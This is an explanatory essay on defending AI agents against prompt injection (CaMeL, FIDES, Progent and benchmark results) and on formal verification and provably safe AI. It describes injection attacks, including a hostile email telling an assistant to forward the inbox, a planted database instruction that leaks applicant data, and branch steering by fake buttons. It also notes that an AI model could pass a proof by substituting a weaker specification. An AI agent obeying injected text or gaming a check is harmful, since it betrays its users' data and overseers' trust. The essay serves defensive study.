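- In 2020 attackers slipped code into the system that SolarWinds used to build its network software. The company then signed the infected update itself and sent it to about 18,000 customers.
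- In July 2024 a genuine but faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved.

If you let an app read your calendar, the calendar's server gives the app an access token, a string that nobody can feasibly guess or forge. The token grants specific rights, such as reading one calendar until Friday, and the server checks it at every request. The server can't tell who is holding the token or why, so a thief can use a stolen token until it expires, and an employee authorized to open customer records can copy and sell them.

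AI agents add a new version of this problem. An email assistant holds its user's access tokens, so if a hostile email gets it to forward the whole inbox, the mail server receives a valid request from an approved program. A rule that catches this has to check whether the instruction came from the user or the email.

### Separating instructions from data

Database programmers had a similar problem. A website might build a command by pasting in the name a visitor types, as in "find the customer called ___". An attacker could type a quotation mark to end the name early, then add a second command, such as one that deletes all the records. Parameterized queries fixed this by sending the database the command first, with a blank in it, and the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types only as a name. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection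 in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes such episodes as cases where detection failed and structural defenses succeeded.

A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and it may follow an instruction wherever it appears. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the separation between instructions and data must be enforced outside the model.

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed splitting an assistant between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model can use tools, such as sending email, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in CaMeL, a system that adds labels to the data and a rule for each action. Willison welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction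 for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after more than two years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

### CaMeL and an email assistant

Suppose you tell your assistant, "Find Bob's address in my email and tell him the meeting is at 3pm." This is close to an example in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). CaMeL would handle it as follows:

1. The privileged model sees your request and a list of tools, but none of your email. It writes a short program:

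```
emails  = read_inbox()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", emails)
send_email(to=address, text="The meeting is at 3pm")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and labels them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns something in the form of an email address. The interpreter gives this address the same label as the emails, because it depends on them.
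4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the rule for `send_email`. The rule might require the recipient's address to come from you or from your contacts. This address came from the emails, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks you to confirm it.

Suppose one of the emails contains an order to forward your inbox to a stranger. The quarantined model may well follow it, but it has no tools, and the program has no forwarding step. A subtler attacker writes that Bob has a new address and gives their own. The program then runs as planned but with the wrong recipient. Willison's two models alone would have sent the message, but CaMeL's label stops it in step 4.

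A correct rule also works as well on the hundredth attempt as on the first. Narisetty and colleagues contrast this with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025 that relied on its training to resist injected instructions. In one set of coding tests, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

The standard test for such defenses is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, where attackers plant instructions in the data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the same model without a defense. None of the attacks CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded, but it processed and produced nearly three times as much text as the undefended model.

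### When one agent instructs another

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) split AgentDojo's tasks among several cooperating agents. The team, which includes one of CaMeL's designers, turned off CaMeL's rules about data to test the protected plan by itself. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it.

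All the remaining successful attacks exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its trusted user, so an instruction planted in the database became part of its plan, and it emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

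Peters-Gill and colleagues kept untrusted text away from every planner by sending instructions and data between agents separately, much as a parameterized query separates commands from data. None of the benchmark's 949 attacks on each model succeeded against this design. Because those attacks were fixed and did not adapt to the defense, the result is weaker evidence of security than the design itself.

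### FIDES

CaMeL writes its whole plan before it reads anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which instead lets the planning model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. FIDES hides any untrusted text in that result and gives the model only a name for it, such as `email_1.body`, which the model can pass to a tool.

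Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. Under two basic rules, an agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data didn't influence the choice, and may send data only to people allowed to read it.

Sometimes the planner needs to know something about the hidden text. If you ask it to add any meeting requests to your calendar, for example, it has to find out whether there are any. FIDES can restrict a quarantined model to answering "yes" or "no", and a policy can allow the planner to act on that answer. An attacker can still change the answer, but can't fit a new instruction into a single bit.

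Costa and colleagues found that a fixed AgentDojo attack genuinely succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. FIDES allowed no successes with its rules on, but allowed 21 with them off because the planner could look at the hidden text. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
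| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The rules alone stopped every attack, and hiding the data restored some of the usefulness lost to the rules. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Many of the banking failures were by design, because those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

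Microsoft released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework in May 2026, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*. Microsoft also describes an attack in which someone posts a request in a public project asking a coding assistant to add information from a private project as a comment. FIDES's rule about readers would block that comment however the attacker worded the request.

### The price in usefulness

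AgentDojo favors defenses that plan ahead, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks that all require such changes. In one, a website emails a one-time code that the agent must find and enter to continue. The paper compares CaMeL with two more flexible designs. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions that can change during the task, and DRIFT makes a plan but lets a model approve departures from it. The table gives the range across three commercial models, with no attack.

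| Defense | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 52–60% |
| DRIFT | 30–37% |
| Progent | 7–25% |
| PIGuard (a learned detector) | 10–12% |
| CaMeL | 0% |

CaMeL's fixed rules also let no attacks through, but the agent finished no tasks. Learned defenses can make an agent less useful too. PIGuard, for example, did badly because it mistook helpful instructions for attacks.

These defenses reduce task completion less when tasks are predictable and models are better. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, Progent and ROPE, which checks where sensitive values came from, lowered the completion rate by at most 7 points.

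### Who writes the rules

Someone also has to write the rules and decide which data to trust. A payment rule might require that the recipient and the amount both come from trusted sources. A company's security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues check the agent's whole plan against such rules before the agent starts, so it doesn't spend an hour analyzing an alert and then find that it can't take the last step. If the plan could break a rule, their program shows the planner how, and the planner tries again.

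A missing or mistaken rule can leave a gap that correct checking will not close. Narisetty and colleagues point out that labels can be wrong from the start, for example if a user pastes a stranger's text into their own request. They also report that FIDES treats data with no label as trusted.

Having a model write the permission rules saves work, but attackers can try to fool that model. Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent, which uses a model to write its rules, by disguising malicious actions as necessary steps so that the model would permit them. This adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack and 25.8% with no defense. The result is encouraging but limited, because they used a small model and a single handwritten attack, and they build similar security tools themselves.

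### What attackers can still do

With CaMeL and FIDES, a model still reads untrusted text, so an attacker can still lie to it. If you ask for a summary of a document, the document's author may be able to make the summary misleading. No rule about actions prevents this, and CaMeL was not designed to.

An attacker may also be able to choose among the steps already in the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents need plans with many branches, such as "if a pop-up appears, close it". A fake button can make an agent take a branch that is valid but dangerous in the circumstances. A newer defense, COBRA, checks the requests that the agent's computer sends to websites and other services. But *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) leaves open how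 COBRA could check values that never appear in a request, or the meaning of free-form text.

Information can also leak through the plan. Suppose a program sets `reply` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private email mentions a merger. If the email doesn't, the line that changes `reply` never runs, so CaMeL doesn't add the email's label to `reply`. Anyone who receives the "no" still learns that the email doesn't mention a merger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this kind of gap in CaMeL's tracking. One leaked bit is usually tolerable, but an attacker who can run the program repeatedly may learn more.

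The hardest case is a request that deliberately hands control to outside text, such as "do everything on the to-do list at this address". In Ma and colleagues' fixed test, attacks on one model with no defense succeeded on 87.5% of such tasks. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11%, but Progent and DRIFT did so partly by limiting the agent to reading, which often leaves the job undone. The assistant could instead ask the user to approve each action, but people soon get tired of reading the prompts and start clicking "yes".

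### Which defensive tasks can become permission checks

This approach suits tasks where someone can say in advance who may do what. The table starts with the tasks where a fixed rule can provide most of the protection.

| Task | What a fixed rule can check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | The vendor's key signed this version, and it is newer than the installed one | Whether the vendor's code is safe |
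| Payments | The account holder approved this recipient and amount | Whether someone deceived the account holder |
| Malware | The program is on an approved list | Whether to approve a new program |
| Intrusion detection | This account may connect to this machine | Whether the person using the account is its owner |
| Fraud | The transaction is within set limits | Whether the customer's story is true |

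With signed updates, the vendor judges whether the code is safe and can test it for weeks before signing it. A malware detector has to classify a file in seconds, and an attacker may have written that file to fool it. A list of approved programs also lets people vet code in advance. This can work well on a cash machine, which runs the same few programs for years, but it works less well on a programmer's laptop, where new code runs all day. Attackers can also misuse programs that are already on the list.

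A bank's app can show the customer the recipient and the amount, then sign both with a key stored on the phone. If malware changes the recipient afterwards, the signature becomes invalid. But a scammer who poses as the bank and talks the customer into paying gets a valid signature, so the bank still needs a way to detect unusual payments.

Intrusion detection exists largely because permission checks fail. An intruder with a stolen password passes those checks, and odd behavior may be the only sign of the break-in. Rules about which machines may connect can limit where the intruder goes next, but a person or a program still has to detect the intruder.

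CaMeL protects a user from other people's instructions, so it doesn't prevent jailbreaks, where the user asks for something dangerous. A developer can restrict the most sensitive abilities to customers whose identity it has checked, but the developer still needs to recognize harmful requests from everyone else.

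## Proving software and AI systems correct

A permission check protects nothing if the code that performs it is wrong. Cryptographers have the same problem, because a sound cipher still needs a program to run it and a safe place to keep the key. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing and Specter, 2021) examined the known vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. Only 27.2% were cryptographic, while 37.2% were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch.

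### Sound ciphers in faulty code

The best-known memory error is Heartbleed, which engineers found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for TLS. A computer can check that another is still connected by sending it some data, along with the data's length, and getting the same data back. OpenSSL didn't compare the stated length with the real one. *attack of the week openssl heartbleed* (2014) describes the flaw as a missing bounds check that let an attacker request up to 64 kilobytes of a server's private memory.

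The attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked. *The Heartbleed Bug* reports that some of the engineers who found the bug tried it on their own servers and stole private keys and passwords without leaving a trace. OpenSSL had shipped the flaw for two years, but older versions did not have it.

Keys can also be weak from the start. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed some code from OpenSSL because a checking tool had flagged it. That code supplied most of the randomness for new keys. Until someone noticed in 2008, new keys differed mainly in a process number with about 32,000 possible values. An attacker could try every value, however long the key was.

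AI models are now good at finding such mistakes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found weaknesses in the most popular cryptographic libraries, some of which let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt traffic. All the weaknesses came from errors in the code rather than in the algorithms.

Two of Claude's findings were in wolfSSL, a TLS library. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes a missing check on the type of signature in a certificate, which let an attacker impersonate websites without anyone's private key. The maintainers released a patch 13 days after Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RSSMAMA7 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes a flaw affecting messages that carry a tag to reveal tampering. One of wolfSSL's decryption functions calculated the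 correct tag, wrote it over the tag it was supposed to check, and reported success without comparing the two.

### What a proof checker does

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program meets its specification on every input. Writing the specification takes care. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

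HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library, provides a small real example. One of its algorithms, Poly1305, calculates tags like the one wolfSSL failed to check. It uses numbers of up to 130 bits and keeps only the remainder after dividing by the prime $2^{130} - 5$. Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *HACL∗*, specify this arithmetic in six lines. The line for addition amounts to

```
add(a, b) = (a + b) % prime
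```

where `%` means "remainder after division by". Processors handle 64 bits at a time, so the fast version splits each number into three pieces, with $a = a_0 + 2^{44}a_1 + 2^{88}a_2$. It adds two numbers piece by piece and leaves the carrying for later. This works because

$$(a_0 + b_0) + 2^{44}(a_1 + b_1) + 2^{88}(a_2 + b_2) = a + b.$$

The equation holds for ordinary whole numbers, but a 64-bit register goes back to zero when it reaches $2^{64}$. If every piece is below $2^{44}$, each sum is below $2^{45}$ and fits easily, but enough additions without a carry can overflow the register. The programmer must therefore prove that the pieces are small enough wherever the program uses this function, and that a later step carries and takes the remainder correctly.

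The proof checker checks that each claim follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the program if any claim does not. Random tests would almost certainly miss a mistake that occurs only when one 44-bit piece has its largest possible value, which happens in about one random input in 18 trillion. Zinzindohoué and colleagues report that errors in carrying were the leading cause of wrong results in OpenSSL's cryptographic code.

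Finding a proof can take people months, while checking all of HACL\* took about two and a half hours. The result of the check also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a proof from an untrusted person or an AI model is as good as any other that passes.

### The price of seL4 and HACL\*

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the whole machine, so a single bug there can expose every program. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof that the C code of a small kernel, seL4, does what its specification requires. Under the proof's assumptions, seL4 can't crash, loop forever or let a malicious program take it over with a buffer overflow. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that cover the compiled program and show that the kernel enforces its access rules.

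Proofs show that HACL\* never misuses memory, computes what the published standard requires, and has no branches or memory accesses that depend on secrets. They don't show that Poly1305 is a secure algorithm. For that, cryptographers rely on reductions and failed attacks.

| | seL4 (2009) | HACL\* (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C | 7,225 lines of C |
| Specification | 4,900 lines | 801 lines |
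| Proof | About 200,000 lines | 22,926 lines, including the source code |
| Effort | About 20 person-years, including new tools | From a week to several months per algorithm |

The seL4 proof took roughly half a working day for each line of C, while designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. The verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through students' projects and work on a second type of processor. The team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take about six person-years.

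Verified code can be fast. While proving their version of Curve25519, a method for agreeing on keys, Zinzindohoué and colleagues found that the widely used program they had modeled it on did some unnecessary arithmetic carries, so they removed them from their version. Mozilla (2017) put the verified code into its Firefox browser, where it performed 19,500 operations a second, compared with 15,100 for the code it replaced.

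### Attacks outside the proof

Formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", according to the seL4 website. They also depend on assumptions about everything underneath the program. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct, and that the hardware works as described. The kernel can do things that the proof rules out if a chip is faulty, a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, or a device such as a network card writes directly to memory and overwrites the kernel.

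The proof that seL4 keeps secrets doesn't cover timing. Suppose two programs are forbidden to communicate but take turns running on the same processor. The first can either fill the processor's cache (a small, fast memory) or leave it alone. The second can tell which the first did by timing its own work. By repeating this, the first program can send the second a message one bit at a time without breaking any rule about memory.

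The kernel can't always prevent this, because many processors have no way to clear all the hidden state that affects speed. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that researchers have built the missing features into an experimental processor. Proofs that seL4 uses them correctly are still in progress.

Cryptographic code usually avoids timing leaks by performing the same steps whatever the key is. But a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, may speed up the program by adding a shortcut that depends on the key. *Breaking Bad* (2024) found such leaks in 5 of the 8 libraries it examined, including one whose source code had been proved free of them.

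Mistakes in specifications are rarer but harder to notice. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that HACL\*'s developers have had to correct a specification twice in nine years of use. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the verified code to particular machines, a very small part of a library that had by then grown to 135,000 lines of C and assembly.

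Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library from his company. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) disputes how much assurance that provides and lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, which fits Bhargavan's experience, and one of these prevented some Signal users from decrypting messages. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM. A proof checker can't catch that kind of error, because a proof that code matches a wrong specification is still valid.

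### AI and the cost of proofs

AI has made proofs much easier to write. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave general-purpose language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that finds many proof steps automatically, and 44% in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust. They succeeded on 27% in Lean, where the programmer has to supply more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny tasks that required only the missing parts of proofs, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

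Most of these tasks were small, and someone had already written the specifications. In early 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, used Claude for a larger task, rewriting the compression library zlib in Lean. The new version comes with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Another researcher then tested it with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The tests revealed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs and a way to crash an unverified file reader, but no memory errors in the verified code.

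seL4's budget suggests how far costs could fall. Its specification took about four person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the proof and tools. If AI wrote the whole proof, a small team might verify a kernel in months.

That estimate is optimistic, because the two jobs weren't separate. Attempts to prove seL4 correct led to about 300 changes in the specification, and roughly half of the changes at that stage fixed real bugs. When a proof fails, someone has to decide whether the program or the specification is wrong. An AI model that may edit both could make the proof succeed by substituting a weaker specification, like the one that accepts an empty list from a sorting program. People therefore still need to read the specification, but it is usually much shorter than the program.

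### Proposals for provably safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs to make AI systems themselves safe. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only reliable way to control AI that is much smarter than people, because even such an AI can't do what is mathematically impossible. They proposed having an AI write an ordinary program that does a neural network's job, along with a proof that the program is safe, rather than proving theorems about the huge network directly. Hardware would run only programs with valid proofs, so nobody would need to trust the AI.

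*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and others (2024), describes a broader approach with three parts. A world model predicts how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

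Suppose a neural network decides how fast to charge a battery, and the battery must stay below 62 °C. The world model states that the temperature rises by less than 2 degrees a minute during charging, and never rises when the current is off. Each minute, a small verified program reads the temperature and cuts the current if it is 60 °C or more. The proof has two cases:

- If the reading is below 60 °C, the battery will still be below 62 °C a minute later, whatever the network decides.
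- If the reading is between 60 °C and 62 °C, the current is off, so the temperature can't rise any further.

A battery that starts below 62 °C therefore stays below it. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it holds even if the network is vulnerable to many adversarial examples or has a backdoor. But the guarantee fails if the thermometer is wrong, or if a damaged battery heats up with the current off.

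Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple designed to develop this approach. The plan was for AI to help experts build world models and specifications, then train a controller and prove it safe for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. In 2025 ARIA shifted the program's emphasis from training its own AI to tools for writing and checking the models and proofs. The program hasn't yet shown that the method works for a general-purpose AI system.

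### Can anyone prove the world model right?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about the physical world can be no more reliable than the model connecting those symbols to the world. For the threats that worry people most, such as an AI helping to design a dangerous virus, that model would have to cover human bodies and societies in detail. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. Dickson also pointed out that anyone can recheck a proof about software on their own computer, but a proof about a machine in another country gives little assurance unless someone keeps inspecting the machine.

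Supporters reply that "guaranteed" was never supposed to mean "certain". Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale that runs from no explicit model, through models that human experts have fully audited, to models derived from the laws of physics. A model can also be deliberately pessimistic. The battery's model, for example, needs to predict only the fastest the temperature could rise, not the temperature itself. In a 2025 reply to critics, Nora Ammann, who worked on ARIA's program, added that the approach doesn't require a model of the whole world. Engineers already rely on imperfect models to approve bridges and aircraft.

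The comparison with engineering is fair for batteries and electricity grids, but weaker where there is an attacker. Unlike wind on a bridge, an attacker looks for whatever the model leaves out. This happened even with computers, which people design and document themselves. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that uses timing to steal data a processor handles while guessing what a program will do next. Proofs that assumed the processor follows instructions in order didn't cover it.

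Dickson's objection is strongest for AI systems that talk to people. To prove that an assistant's chemistry advice will never contribute to a poisoning, someone would have to model what every reader might do with it and define "contribute". The proposal is most convincing for narrow tasks where an error in the model would probably show up in measurements and a simple program can override the AI.

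### Proofs about a model's answers

A different kind of proof shows only that a particular model produced a particular answer. A company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model's parameters. With each answer, it could then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that running those parameters on the customer's question gives that answer but reveals nothing else about the parameters. A customer could then catch a company that charges for its best model but secretly uses a cheaper one, and a regulator could confirm that the model in use is the one that passed its tests.

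Such proofs take a lot of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. A proof also doesn't show that the model's answer is good. If a network labels a panda a gibbon, the proof confirms that the network's output was "gibbon", and if the model has a backdoor, the proof confirms that the company ran the backdoored model.

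Self-proving models go further and prove that an answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a small neural network to find greatest common divisors. For 77 and 22 the answer is 11, and the network also has to supply two multipliers, such as 1 and −3, because

$$1 \times 77 - 3 \times 22 = 11.$$

The verifier checks this sum and confirms that 11 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 77 and 22 must also divide the left side, and therefore 11, so no common divisor is larger than 11. The check works for every pair of numbers and doesn't depend on how the network was trained. A malicious network can fail to produce a valid proof, but it can't get a wrong answer accepted.

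The network learned to give correct answers about 99% of the time, but after training on examples of accepted proofs, it could prove its answer for only about 60% of inputs. Adding the intermediate steps of the calculation to those examples raised that share to 96%. For harder problems, the verifier can send the model a series of random queries, which leaves a small, known chance of accepting a wrong answer.

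A proof for each answer is much more useful than a good test score against an attacker who chooses the input. An AI model can offer the same protection by writing a program along with a proof that Lean or F\*, the language used for HACL\*, can check. But this kind of checking requires a definition of a correct answer, and nobody has one for identifying pandas or malicious emails.
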